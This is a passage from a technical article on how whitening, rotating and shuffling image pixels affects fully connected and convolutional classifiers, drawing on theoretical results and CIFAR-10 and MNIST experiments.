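The sums for a test image x change by −ηGXᵀx, in which the pixels appear only in the inner products of x with the training images. The later layers receive only Z, so the updates to their weights depend on the pixels only through Z.

The initial distribution of Z also depends only on K. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, each row of Z starts as a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix K. The training labels and the Gram matrix of the combined training and test images therefore determine the probability distribution of every prediction, however long training lasts.

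*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) gives another proof by comparing two training runs. One uses the original images, and the other uses rotated images with the starting weights rotated to match. The first layer computes the same sums in both runs, so the weight gradients differ only by the rotation, and so do the weights after each update. The two networks therefore make identical predictions throughout training. Since the rotated starting weights were just as probable as the original ones, rotating the images makes no difference on average.

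Training such a network on rotated images therefore reveals nothing about its features, because the outcome follows from the theorem. A run on rotated images may differ in accuracy from a run on the original images by a fraction of a percentage point, but so would two runs on the original images with different starting weights.

### Learners that depend on the axes

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to the training images and the test image leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. His examples include the perceptron, support vector machines with most of the usual kernels, and multilayer networks with spherically symmetric starting weights. Any algorithm that first converts the data to principal components also qualifies, because PCA finds the same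 components whichever axes it starts from. Rescaling each pixel to the same variance, a common step in preparing images, breaks this invariance if it is done before PCA.

Convolution makes a learning algorithm sensitive to a change of basis. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so each sum combines only neighbouring pixels. To compute the same sums from rotated images, the layer would generally need a separate weight for every coordinate, which a small shared grid does not provide.

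An L1 penalty also makes a learning algorithm sensitive to a change of basis. It adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which favours rules that use few pixels. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty rises to 1.41. The L2 penalty uses the sum of squares instead, which is 1 in both cases.

Adam and AdaGrad, two widely used variants of gradient descent, depend on the axes because they divide each weight's step by a measure of that weight's gradients so far. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). The first step of either method keeps only the signs, so both weights change by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If a rotation of the images turns the gradient into (5, 0), the first step goes in the direction (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes, so the two runs differ after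 one step. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient itself in both cases.

The starting weights matter too. Independent weights from a uniform distribution are not isotropic. Among independent random weights, only Gaussian ones are.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, sort training methods for fully connected networks by the changes of basis that leave their predictions unaffected:

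| Training method | Reordering the pixels | Any rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Gaussian starting weights, with or without an L2 penalty | No effect | No effect | Can matter |
| Gradient descent with an L1 penalty | No effect | Can matter | Can matter |
| Adam or AdaGrad, independent and identically distributed starting weights | No effect | Can matter | Can matter |
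| Newton's method, starting weights of zero, no penalty | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature is the covariance matrix of the images, apart from a constant factor. Wadia and colleagues show that in this case each Newton step on the original images gives the same predictions as a gradient descent step on whitened ones. Whitening has no effect on Newton's method because the method already cancels the differences in variance that whitening removes.

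### What whitening does to K

Gradient descent on a fully connected network cannot detect a rotation, but whitening also rescales the data and so changes K. The effect is greatest when there are no more images than dimensions.

Apart from a factor of n, the covariance matrix of centred images is XXᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K. Whitening turns all of these eigenvalues into ones (again apart from a common factor). If n ≤ d and no image is a weighted sum of the others, then K has n non-zero eigenvalues and no zeros. After whitening they all equal 1, and the only symmetric matrix with that property is the identity. (Subtracting the mean image makes one eigenvalue zero, so the inner product of every pair is −1/n instead of 0. The argument is otherwise the same.)

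After whitening, every image has the same length and is perpendicular to every other. Measured by inner product, two photographs of the same dog are no more alike than a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry. The consequences depend on which images the experimenter used to compute the whitening matrix.

If the experimenter computes the whitening from both the training and the test images, the inner product of each test image with each training image is zero, so training never changes the first-layer sums for the test images. The network may still fit all the training labels, but its answers on the test images are unrelated to what those images show. Wadia and colleagues conclude that the network can't generalise and that its accuracy on new images will be at chance.

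Experimenters more often compute the matrix from the training images alone and apply it to the test images afterwards. The training images are then perpendicular to one another, but the test images are not perpendicular to them. With K equal to the identity for the training images, the update rules give

change in Z for a test image = Σ cᵢ × (change in Z for training image i),

where cᵢ is the inner product of the whitened test image with the i-th whitened training image. These inner products are the coefficients of the weighted sum of training images that comes closest to the test image. For example, if a and b above are the only training images, the test image (0.8, 0.3) is exactly halfway between them. Its inner products with a and b are 1.04 and 0.42 before whitening, and 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. Training therefore changes its first-layer sums by the average of the changes for a and b.

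The content of the training images can affect the predictions only through this interpolation. The weights in the later layers, which make up most of a typical network, depend on the training labels but not on the training images. A network trained this way can do better than chance, but Wadia and colleagues expect it to do worse than one trained on unwhitened images.

When there are more images than dimensions, whitening removes only part of the information in K. Before whitening, it takes nd − d(d − 1)/2 numbers to specify K, which is the number of pixel values minus the number of free parameters in a rotation. After whitening it takes (n − d)d. The difference is d(d + 1)/2, exactly the number of variances and covariances. For 5,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 values each, whitening removes about 44% of the numbers, and for 50,000 images about 3%. Wadia and colleagues therefore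 expect whitening to have little effect when n is much larger than d. (The count treats all numbers as equally useful, however, and their own experiments still found a clear gap on CIFAR-10 at the largest training sets.)

### Learning speed and early stopping

A linear model shows how a learner makes use of the covariance during training. The model predicts a label with a single weighted sum of the pixels, and training minimises the squared error. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, an idealisation called gradient flow, each principal component of the images evolves separately. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, wᵢ the weight on that component, and wᵢ* the value that fits the training data best. The slope of the loss is proportional to λᵢ, so the weight approaches its final value at rate λᵢ:

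wᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) wᵢ(0) + (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) wᵢ*.

The pair of pixels with correlation 0.9 has eigenvalues of 1.9 for brightness and 0.1 for contrast. Starting from zero, the brightness weight gets halfway to its final value at t = 0.36 and the contrast weight at t = 6.9, which is 19 times as long. After whitening, both weights get halfway at t = 0.69.

| Time | Brightness learned | Contrast learned | Either one, after whitening |
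|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 18% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 100% |

With more images than dimensions, the fully trained linear model makes the same predictions with or without whitening. The order of learning matters because people usually stop training early, when the error on a separate set of images is lowest. Suppose the correct weights are 1 for brightness and 0 for contrast, but random errors in the training labels make 0.5 the best-fitting weight for contrast. At t = 2.4, a model trained on the original pixels has learned nearly all of the brightness weight but only about a fifth of the spurious contrast weight, and its squared error on new images is about 0.00135 above the minimum. A model trained on whitened pixels learns both weights at the same rate, and its excess error never falls below about 0.0247, roughly 18 times as high.

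The advantage depends on the labels. If contrast determined the label and the errors affected brightness, a learner trained on the original pixels would pick up the errors first. Wadia and colleagues note that learning the high-variance components first is often beneficial, and in photographs those components are the broad patterns in which camera noise makes up the smallest share of the variation. A drop in accuracy after whitening can therefore mean that the learner relied on learning these components first, but does not by itself show that covariances distinguish the classes.

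Rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so it does not disturb this order for a linear model trained by gradient descent.

### The cost of ignoring the axes

An algorithm that is unaffected by rotation does equally well on a problem and on every rotated version of it, so it can need many more training examples than an algorithm designed for only one version.

Li and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage of rotation invariance with images in which one randomly chosen pixel is +1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The label is the sign of that pixel, so adding up the pixel values always gives the right answer. But a rotation-invariant learner does badly if it has had fewer than d/2 training images, where d is the number of values in an image. In at least half of the test images, the non-zero pixel was zero in every training image, so the test image is perpendicular to all of them. Its inner products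 with them are zero whether the label is +1 or −1, and the learner can only guess. The overall error is therefore at least 25%. For images with 3,072 values, this holds for any training set of up to 1,535 images.

Ng proved that when labels depend on whether one of d coordinates exceeds a threshold, any rotation-invariant algorithm has some distribution of inputs for which it needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error of ε. With an L1 penalty, logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d, as long as a rule with a few moderate weights works well. In simulations with one relevant coordinate and 100 training examples, the error of the L1 version stayed low even with 1,000 coordinates, while the error of the L2 version quickly approached 50%.

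Ng's bound is a worst case, and the hard distribution may differ between algorithms, so a problem that is hard for one way of training a fully connected network might be easy for another. Li and colleagues found a single task that is hard for every rotation-invariant learner. The pixels are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the label records whether the sum of squares is larger in the first half of the image or in the second. Any rotation-invariant learner needs on the order of d² examples to get the error below a certain fixed level.

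The proof is a counting argument. Rotating white Gaussian data doesn't change its distribution, so learning this rule is as hard as learning an unknown rotation of it. A rotation has on the order of d² free parameters. The distribution of the images is already known, so only the labels carry information about the rotation, and each label provides at most one bit.

The number of examples a small convolutional network needs does not depend on d. Its design already squares the filtered values and adds them up within each half of the image, which leaves very little to learn. The comparison therefore measures the value of building the right structure into a network, on a task chosen to suit that structure. A wide enough fully connected network can represent the same rule, but the training algorithm does not favour it over a rotated version. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the task on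 CIFAR-10, where the labels recorded which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks again did consistently better than fully connected ones.

These bounds don't apply to Adam, because it depends on the axes, but reordering the pixels the same way in every image still makes no difference when Adam trains a fully connected network. Li and colleagues also give a task for this case. Each image is a row of d pixels with two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel, and the label indicates which. A learner unaffected by such reordering needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network can learn the rule perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability, however long the row is.

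### Noisy labels

Several of these results apply only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Warmuth and colleagues used d mutually perpendicular images, each with d pixels of value +1 or −1, and took the value of one pixel as the label. After training on k of these images, a rotation-invariant learner has an expected squared error of at least 1 − k/d, averaged over all d images. This bound falls to zero when k = d. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as dimensions, so we can learn little about it from bounds of this kind.

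Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, extended the argument to larger training sets by adding noise to the labels. Their training set contains m copies of d perpendicular images, and each label is the value of one pixel plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Any rotation-invariant learner then has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

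((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

With σ² = 1 and ten copies, this is about 0.09 for large d. The proof applies a random rotation to the problem before the learner receives it. The rotation doesn't change how well an invariant learner performs, so the learner cannot beat the best method for the randomly rotated problem, and that method has to allow for every direction.

A small change to the network avoids the bound. In what the paper calls a spindly network, each weight wᵢ is the product of two parameters, uᵢ and vᵢ, which gradient descent adjusts instead of the weight itself. Larger weights then change faster than those near zero, so the few useful weights grow before the others have fitted much noise. The weights pass very close to the correct solution before they begin to fit the noise, which makes early stopping effective.

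Sensitivity to the axes does not always help a learning algorithm. Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam and AdaGrad moved away from solutions that use few pixels, and learned the noise before the signal. Whether a fully connected network trained with Adam does better or worse on rotated images would therefore depend partly on the optimiser.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, obtained a similar result for classification. In their model, the inputs are white Gaussian vectors and only s of the d coordinates affect the label. Each label is a class drawn at random, with probabilities given by a logistic function of those s coordinates. This is called a hard label, while a soft label is the probability itself. With hard labels, the excess risk of every rotation-invariant learner (its expected loss above the lowest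 achievable) is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n, even when the number of examples n exceeds d. With soft labels, ordinary logistic regression can recover the correct weights exactly once n exceeds d.

For a spindly network with early stopping, Ghosh and colleagues give an excess risk on the order of (s log d)/n. With d = 3,072 and s = 5, that is about 76 times smaller than the bound for invariant learners, if the unknown constants are equal. But their theorem also contains two terms that do not shrink as n grows, so it does not guarantee an advantage for very large training sets. Simulations with at most a few active coordinates and early stopping for both methods were consistent with the two rates.

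These bounds apply only partly to photographs. The two noisy-label results are for inputs with the same variance in every direction, which is true of whitened photographs but not ordinary ones. In ordinary photographs, a rotation-invariant learner can still benefit from the order of the eigenvalues. The class of a photograph also rarely depends on just a few individual pixels.

### Directions visible only in higher cumulants

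Whitening each class separately leaves only higher-order differences between the classes. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies how many examples a learner needs to detect such differences, using an artificial task called the spiked cumulant model.

One class consists of white Gaussian noise. Each example of the other class starts as white Gaussian noise, with a multiple of a fixed pattern u added or subtracted at random. This raises the variance along u from 1 to 1 + β, where β sets the strength of the pattern. Whitening the class then brings the variance along u back to 1. Both classes now have mean zero and identity covariance, and they differ only in cumulants of order four and above.

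The difference can still be large. In the experiments β was 10, which gives the second class an excess kurtosis of −2β²/(1 + β)² ≈ −1.65 along u. A histogram of the second class along u has two humps, near −0.95 and +0.95, while a histogram of the first class is a single bell curve. Someone who knew u could classify about 71% of individual examples correctly. The two classes are identical in any direction perpendicular to u, so the difficulty is in finding u.

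With unlimited computing time, an algorithm needs on the order of d examples to tell the two distributions apart reliably. It could try every possible pattern u and keep the one that fits best, but if each entry of u is +1 or −1, there are 2^d patterns to try. Székely and colleagues find that algorithms whose running time grows at most as a power of d need on the order of d² examples. This second result relies on the low-degree conjecture, an unproved but widely tested assumption about which problems efficient algorithms can solve.

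Whitening increases the number of examples an efficient algorithm needs to find u. Without whitening, the data would have high variance along u, and on the order of d examples would be enough. After whitening, the simplest useful statistics are of fourth order, and the algorithm needs on the order of d² examples. For d = 3,072, d² is about 9.4 million, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, though the theory gives only the rate of growth and not the actual number of examples needed.

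The experiments compared a fully trained two-layer network with a random-features model, which has a similar structure but trains only the last layer, so its first-layer weights stay fixed at random values. They used this task and a simpler one, in which the second class is Gaussian with a higher variance along u.

| Difference between the classes | Examples needed by the trained network | Examples needed by random features |
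|---|---|---|
| Variance along u | Order d | Order d² |
| Fourth and higher cumulants along u | Order d² | Still at chance with order d² |

The trained networks succeeded because some of their first-layer weights turned towards u. A random-features model cannot adjust its first layer. According to earlier theoretical work that Székely and colleagues cite, such a model can fit only quadratic functions of the input with on the order of d² examples, but this task requires a fourth-order function.

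A fully connected network can therefore learn from higher-order statistics even though rotating its inputs does not affect how well it learns, if it has enough examples and can change its first layer. In a second experiment, with data closer to pictures, Székely and colleagues generated smooth random patterns of only 20 pixels and sharpened them to create edges. They then trained networks to distinguish these from Gaussian patterns with the same mean and covariance. Networks that could change their first-layer weights learned the task, but a network whose first-layer weights barely moved did not, even with 20,000 examples.

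## Training classifiers on whitened images

The theorem about K predicts chance accuracy for a fully connected network only when the whitening matrix is computed from the training and test images together and there are no more images than dimensions. In other cases, it does not predict how much whitening reduces accuracy. Wadia and colleagues measured this reduction on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

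### Full whitening and the number of images

The simplest model that Wadia and colleagues trained was linear. To produce its inputs, they passed each CIFAR-10 picture through a small convolutional network with random, untrained weights and whitened the network's 512 outputs. They used training sets of 128 to 5,120 pictures. They solved the gradient-flow equation exactly, found the moment when the error on a separate validation set was lowest, and recorded the test error at that moment.

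The experimenters also trained fully connected networks directly on the pixels. These networks had two hidden layers, with 2,000 units per layer for CIFAR-10 and 512 per layer for MNIST. They trained each network until it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, and repeated the training with twenty random seeds for each dataset size.

Both kinds of model behaved as the theorem predicts. When the whitening matrix was computed from all the images and there were fewer images than dimensions, accuracy was at chance, which is 10% for ten classes. On MNIST, accuracy rose above chance once the dataset exceeded 276 images, although each image has 784 pixels. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Wadia and colleagues counted 276 directions with an eigenvalue above a hundred-thousandth of the largest.

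When the whitening matrix was computed from the training images alone, the models did better than chance but worse than models trained on the original images. Accuracy recovered only gradually as the datasets grew. On the largest CIFAR-10 dataset, which had more than ten times as many images as dimensions, the fully connected networks still showed a 20% performance gap (probably percentage points, since the plots show test error).

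Lost information probably doesn't explain a gap this large. By the count in the previous section, whitening 50,000 images removes only about 3% of the numbers needed to specify K. Early stopping can't explain it either, because these networks trained until they fitted almost every label. A network with about 10 million weights can fit 50,000 labels in many different ways. On ordinary photographs, gradient descent tends to find a fit that relies on the broad patterns it learns first, while on whitened ones it can just as easily fit the labels using the directions that were faintest before whitening.

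The convolutional network was a wide residual network with 28 layers and shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them. The theorem does not cover it, because its first layer is not fully connected. Wadia and colleagues used ZCA whitening to preserve the local structure of the pictures, computed the whitening matrix from the training images, and tried thirteen training sets of 10 to 40,960 images. Whitening again reduced accuracy. Accuracy began to recover before the training set reached 3,072 images, but a gap remained beyond that size. Wadia and colleagues suggest that an architecture with built-in assumptions about image statistics can counter the effect of whitening.

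This last result is less certain than the others because it comes from two random seeds per size and the paper describes the training inconsistently. According to the main text, training used a cosine learning-rate schedule over a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training set). According to the appendix, it used a learning rate of 0.001 until the training error fell below 0.001.

Whitening also made training faster. With 50 or more training images, the fully connected networks reached the accuracy cutoff in fewer epochs on whitened CIFAR-10 images, and with large training sets they needed about a hundredth as many. However, this only measures how quickly a network fits its training labels. A faint direction that contains mostly noise helps a network tell training images apart but not classify new ones, so the fast fitting and the poor accuracy on new images may have the same cause.

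Part of the speed-up may come from whitening's effect on the mean image. Apart from whitening, the only preprocessing was scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the unwhitened images all shared a large common component, which slows gradient descent. Whitening shrank that component along with the other strong ones. Subtracting the mean image from both the whitened and unwhitened images would remove this difference.

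### Which images to compute the matrix from

Estimating a covariance matrix from too few images is also a problem with real photographs. In *Optimization-based Whitening*, a student project at Stanford, Zhu computed a ZCA matrix from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, adding a constant of only 0.0000001 to the eigenvalues. Zhu then measured the distance between the covariance matrix of the whitened images and the identity matrix, which was 1 for the training images and 3,296 for the 10,000 test images. Some of the test distance would remain even with a perfect whitening matrix, because a covariance matrix estimated from 10,000 images is itself noisy. Even so, a classifier trained on images whitened this way is tested on images with noticeably different statistics.

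Better whitening of the test images does not guarantee better classification, though. Zhu also tried simpler filters that combine each pixel only with its neighbors in a small window. All eight versions whitened the test images better than ZCA did, with distances of 1,649 to 1,825. But when Zhu used the whitened images to learn features for a classifier, these filters gave accuracies of 48.9% to 53.2%, compared with 56.9% for ZCA. The comparison is confounded because the simpler filters left much more correlation in the training images.

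An experimenter can check how much estimation error contributes to the gap by computing one whitening matrix from a large pool of images and using it for training sets of every size. Wadia and colleagues did this for their linear model, using all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. The model did slightly better than with a matrix computed from its own training set, but still worse than on unwhitened data. Estimation error therefore explains only a small part of the gap for that model.

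That pool included the test images, which experimenters normally keep out of all preprocessing. Leaked test data usually inflates a classifier's measured accuracy, but here, with few images, it reduces accuracy to chance. With 60,000 images and only 512 values per image, no single image has much influence on the matrix, so the leak was probably harmless. It would be safer to compute the matrix from a large set of similar images that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, which would avoid both the leak and most of the estimation error.

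### Leaving the faint directions faint

In a more recent experiment, whitening barely reduced accuracy. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, studied the curvature of the loss function in trained networks. They whitened CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of unequal variances in its inputs, and compared the accuracy with and without whitening in a supplement.

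They whitened only the 100 directions with the largest variance, which hold 90% of the total. They divided each of these directions by its own standard deviation and the other 2,972 by a single number, the square root of the average variance of the top 100. The other 2,972 therefore kept their variances relative to one another and still held about 10% of the total. Full whitening would have raised their share to 97%.

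A fully connected network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 52.7% ± 0.4%, compared with 53.3% ± 0.2% on the original images. With three random seeds for each version, the 0.6-point difference may be due to chance. The network passed 51% test accuracy after three epochs on the whitened images and after five on the originals. Wadia and colleagues reported a speed-up only on the training set, but here the network also improved faster on new images.

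| | Wadia and colleagues | Kühn and Rosenow |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 2,000 units | Two of 128 units |
| Directions brought to variance 1 | All 3,072 | 100 |
| Variance in the faintest 2,972 directions after whitening | 97% | About 10% |
| Learning rate | Same for both versions | Near-optimal for both versions |
| End of training | 99.9% accuracy on the training images | 30 epochs |
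| Random seeds | 20 | 3 |
| Loss of accuracy from whitening | 20% | 0.6 points |

Sample size explains the results at chance, which occurred only with small datasets, but not the difference in the table, because both groups had far more images than dimensions. Both networks were fully connected, but Kühn and Rosenow's had only 410,880 weights, about a twenty-fifth as many as the other, which gave it less capacity to memorise noise. The most likely reason for the smaller loss is that the faint directions stayed faint. Neither comparison tested this with the same network and training, so the network's width and the stopping rule may also have contributed.

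An experimenter could test this explanation by training the same network on several versions of the images, each with a different constant added to the eigenvalues. Recovered accuracy alone would not confirm the explanation, because a very large constant restores the original images, apart from their overall scale, and so restores accuracy whatever caused the loss. Kühn and Rosenow's method avoids this problem because it fully whitens the 100 main directions. Comparing it with full whitening in the same network would show how much of the loss comes from amplified noise and fine detail.

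The learning rate can also bias the comparison, because whitening changes the scale of the inputs. When a linear model minimises half the mean squared error, gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the two pixels with correlation 0.9, this limit is 1.05 before whitening and 2 afterwards, so a step size of 1.5 is stable only after whitening. Wadia and colleagues set the learning rate of their fully connected networks according to the number of training images and used the same rate for both versions. Kühn and Rosenow searched a grid of rates and schedules and chose a combination that was nearly the best for both. The fairest control is to tune the learning rate separately for each version on validation images, with the same number of trials.

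Poor tuning cannot fully explain the earlier results, because Wadia and colleagues' linear model did worse on whitened data even when trained with gradient flow, which has no step size to tune.

Wadia and colleagues also found that a partial correction helped when they trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 unwhitened CIFAR-10 images. They used a second-order method, which, like Newton's method, uses the curvature of the loss and so acts much like whitening. They mixed the curvature matrix with the identity matrix in various proportions. The pure method gave a higher test loss than gradient descent. A roughly equal mixture gave a lower test loss than gradient descent and reached it in fewer steps.

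### Nearest neighbours and patches

Partial whitening is more useful for classifiers that compare images by distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training images closest to a test image and assigns it their most common label. It has no weights to adjust, so how much each direction counts depends on its variance. In the two-pixel example, brightness accounts for 95% of the average squared distance between two images. Partial whitening with a constant of 0.1 reduces this share to 66%, and full whitening reduces it to 50%.

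In unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the 100 directions with the most variance account for 90% of the average squared distance between images, so an image's nearest neighbours mostly have a similar layout of light and colour. Full whitening gives too much weight to the other 2,972 directions, which then account for 97% of the average squared distance. Partial whitening is a compromise between the two. PCA and ZCA whitening give the same neighbours because they differ only by a rotation.

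A short program in louity's *K-nearest-neighbors on CIFAR-10* (2021) reaches 58.4% accuracy with this method. It scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, computes the whitening matrix from the 50,000 training images, and adds 0.1 to the eigenvalues. It includes a mirrored copy of every training image, rescales each whitened image to unit length, and takes a vote among the 50 nearest neighbors, with closer ones counting more.

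The effect of this constant can be estimated from the figures above. A pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the 3,072 values have a total variance of at most 768. If the 2,972 directions with the least variance account for 10% of this total, their average variance is at most 0.026. Adding 0.1 to the eigenvalues leaves these directions with an average variance of at most about 0.2 after whitening, while any direction whose variance was well above 0.1 ends up with a variance close to 1.

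The program does not run the same classifier on unwhitened pixels, so the 58.4% does not show how much accuracy whitening adds. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, followed the same code but kept only 32 principal components, again with a constant of 0.1. They obtained 47% with mirror images and 45% without. (They carried out most of their experiments on grey-scale pictures, so the two programs' results are not directly comparable.)

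Classifiers based on small patches have reached much higher accuracy. Coates, Lee and Ng helped to establish this approach on CIFAR-10 in 2011. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, quote an accuracy of 68.6% for an early version with about 1,000 patches, and built a similar classifier of their own. It works as follows:

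1. Cut patches of 6 by 6 pixels at random from the training images, whiten them with a constant of 0.001, and keep them as a dictionary, together with their negatives.
2. Whiten every patch of the image to be classified and record which 40% of the dictionary entries are closest to it.
3. Add up these records over regions of the image, and train a linear classifier on the totals.

Accuracy was 85.6% with a dictionary of 10,000 patches and 86.7% with 60,000. Replacing the dictionary patches with random Gaussian noise reduced accuracy to 78.6%. This shows that real patches help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of whitening, because the dictionary changed as well.

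A kernel method by Shankar and colleagues classifies an image using a fixed formula for the similarity of two images. Thiry and colleagues report that it reached 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without ZCA whitening and 8.1 points more with it. Their own simpler classifier needed both whitening and the dictionary of real patches.

Patches largely avoid the problem of estimating the covariance matrix. A colour patch of 6 by 6 pixels has 108 values, and each 32-by-32 image contains 729 patches, so the CIFAR-10 training set provides more than 36 million examples. Neighbouring patches overlap and are far from independent, but they still provide much more data per dimension than whole images do. The constants 0.001 and 0.1 are not comparable, because a patch has much less total variance than a whole image.

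### Partial whitening without labels

A network can also learn partial whitening by itself. In contrastive learning, a network learns to turn each unlabeled picture into a short list of numbers, its representation. Training brings the representations of two altered versions of the same picture close together and pushes those of different pictures apart. The alterations are simple, such as cropping, blurring or changing the contrast.

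Torralba and Weiss derived the best representation for a small convolutional network, assuming that image statistics are the same at every position. The loss they analysed has two parts. One measures how much the representation changes when the image is altered, and the other is smallest when the representation is white.

For shifted pictures with added noise of variance σ², the best representation measures the power of the picture at selected frequencies. Let g be the average power at one frequency. Including that frequency in the representation has a cost, per unit of variance, proportional to

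(16σ²g + 8σ⁴)/g².

The cost is 0.16 when the power is 100 times σ², 1.68 when it is ten times σ², and 24 when the two are equal. The best representation drops the frequencies with the highest costs and amplifies the weaker of the rest so that those it keeps vary about equally. It is most sensitive to the middle frequencies, because coarse patterns are already strong and need little amplification, while the finest are too noisy to include. This is partial whitening, applied to the power at each frequency instead of the pixel values.

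Torralba and Weiss then trained such networks, with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and tested the representations with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The filters became sinusoids, as predicted, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was considerably higher than with random, untrained filters. But the 32 partially whitened principal components did about as well as the trained network for most alterations. Torralba and Weiss conclude that partial whitening accounts for most of the improvement.

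Equal accuracy is only indirect evidence for this conclusion, because the two representations could succeed for partly different reasons. The trained network averages its responses over the whole picture and so loses most of the information about position, whereas the principal components keep it. The match also failed for the stronger alterations that researchers use in practice, which combine mirror images, crops of varying size and shape, and larger colour changes. These alterations produced localised filters, which Torralba and Weiss think capture more than partial whitening.

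### From accuracy to features

If a learner does worse on fully whitened images than on the originals, and the controls above are in place, its success on the originals depended on the relative variances of the directions. It acted as if high-variance directions were more informative than low-variance ones. This bias is mostly helpful for neural networks trained on photographs. It is stronger in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which cannot learn to give more weight to a useful low-variance direction. Partial whitening compensates for some of this.

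The gap is much weaker evidence of what a network trained on ordinary photographs has learned, because the network trained on whitened images is a different network. It may have learned poorer versions of the same features, or different features that work less well. Its accuracy also doesn't show that it uses higher-order statistics, because the whitening was pooled over all classes.

A small gap in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Two networks with accuracies of 52.7% and 53.3% could both be right on as many as 52.7% of the test images or as few as 6%. An experimenter can find the actual overlap by comparing the networks' answers image by image. If the networks are fully connected, the experimenter can also compare their first layers directly. Multiplying the first-layer weights of the network trained on whitened images by the whitening matrix gives an equivalent network that accepts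 ordinary (centred) photographs, so both sets of weights apply to the same pixels.

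## Training classifiers on rotated, shuffled or projected images

Whitening changes how much the images vary in each direction. An experimenter can instead change only the axes, or change the axes and then discard some coordinates. Changing the axes makes no difference to a fully connected network trained by gradient descent, so these experiments are informative mainly for networks whose design depends on the pixel grid.

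### A fixed shuffle of the pixels

The simplest rotation is a fixed shuffle, which applies one random reordering of the pixel positions to every training and test image. Each pixel keeps its value but moves to a new place. The entries of the covariance matrix and the higher-order cumulants also change position but keep their values. The shuffle removes only the connection between these statistics and the image grid. A 32-by-32 image has 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels, and on average seven or eight of them are still adjacent after a random shuffle.

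In the 2019 workshop paper *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan trained networks on shuffled images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. In the colour images, shuffling kept each pixel's red, green and blue values together. The convolutional network resembled VGG16, which has many layers of 3-by-3 filters followed by a few fully connected layers. For comparison, Ivan also trained a network with only the fully connected layers. Both networks were trained with Adam and without data augmentation.

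| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The convolutional network lost 1.3 points on digits, 4.7 on clothing and 31.6 on CIFAR-10 when trained on shuffled images. Digits and clothes are centred, so a given pixel means much the same thing in every image and a classifier can do well without knowing which pixels are neighbours. The objects in CIFAR-10 are not centred. On all three collections, the convolutional network trained on shuffled images did slightly worse than the fully connected layers alone.

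In theory, reordering the pixels has no effect on a fully connected network, even one trained with Adam. Consistent with this, the network's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by only 0.14 points, although its accuracy fell by 6.9 points on birds and rose by 4 on frogs. If the starting weights were independent and identically distributed, the shuffle cannot have caused these changes, and they show how much two training runs can differ by chance.

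Ivan also compared the networks' mistakes. The convolutional network was best at ships and cars and most often confused cats with dogs, whether or not the images were shuffled. Its predictions on original and shuffled images had an average correlation of 0.87 across the ten classes. These similarities are weak evidence that the two versions of the network learned similar features, because the correlation includes correct answers, which raise it regardless of the mistakes, and the fully connected network also confused cats with dogs.

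### Milder shuffles and wider filters

A milder shuffle cuts each image into square patches and rearranges them without changing their contents. When Ivan did this with CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped considerably even with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave about 90% of adjacent pixel pairs intact. Either the network also relied on how larger parts of the image fit together, or the artificial edges between patches made the images harder to classify.

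Ivan also swapped each pixel with a randomly chosen one nearby. As the maximum swap distance grew, accuracy fell quickly until it matched the accuracy on fully shuffled images.

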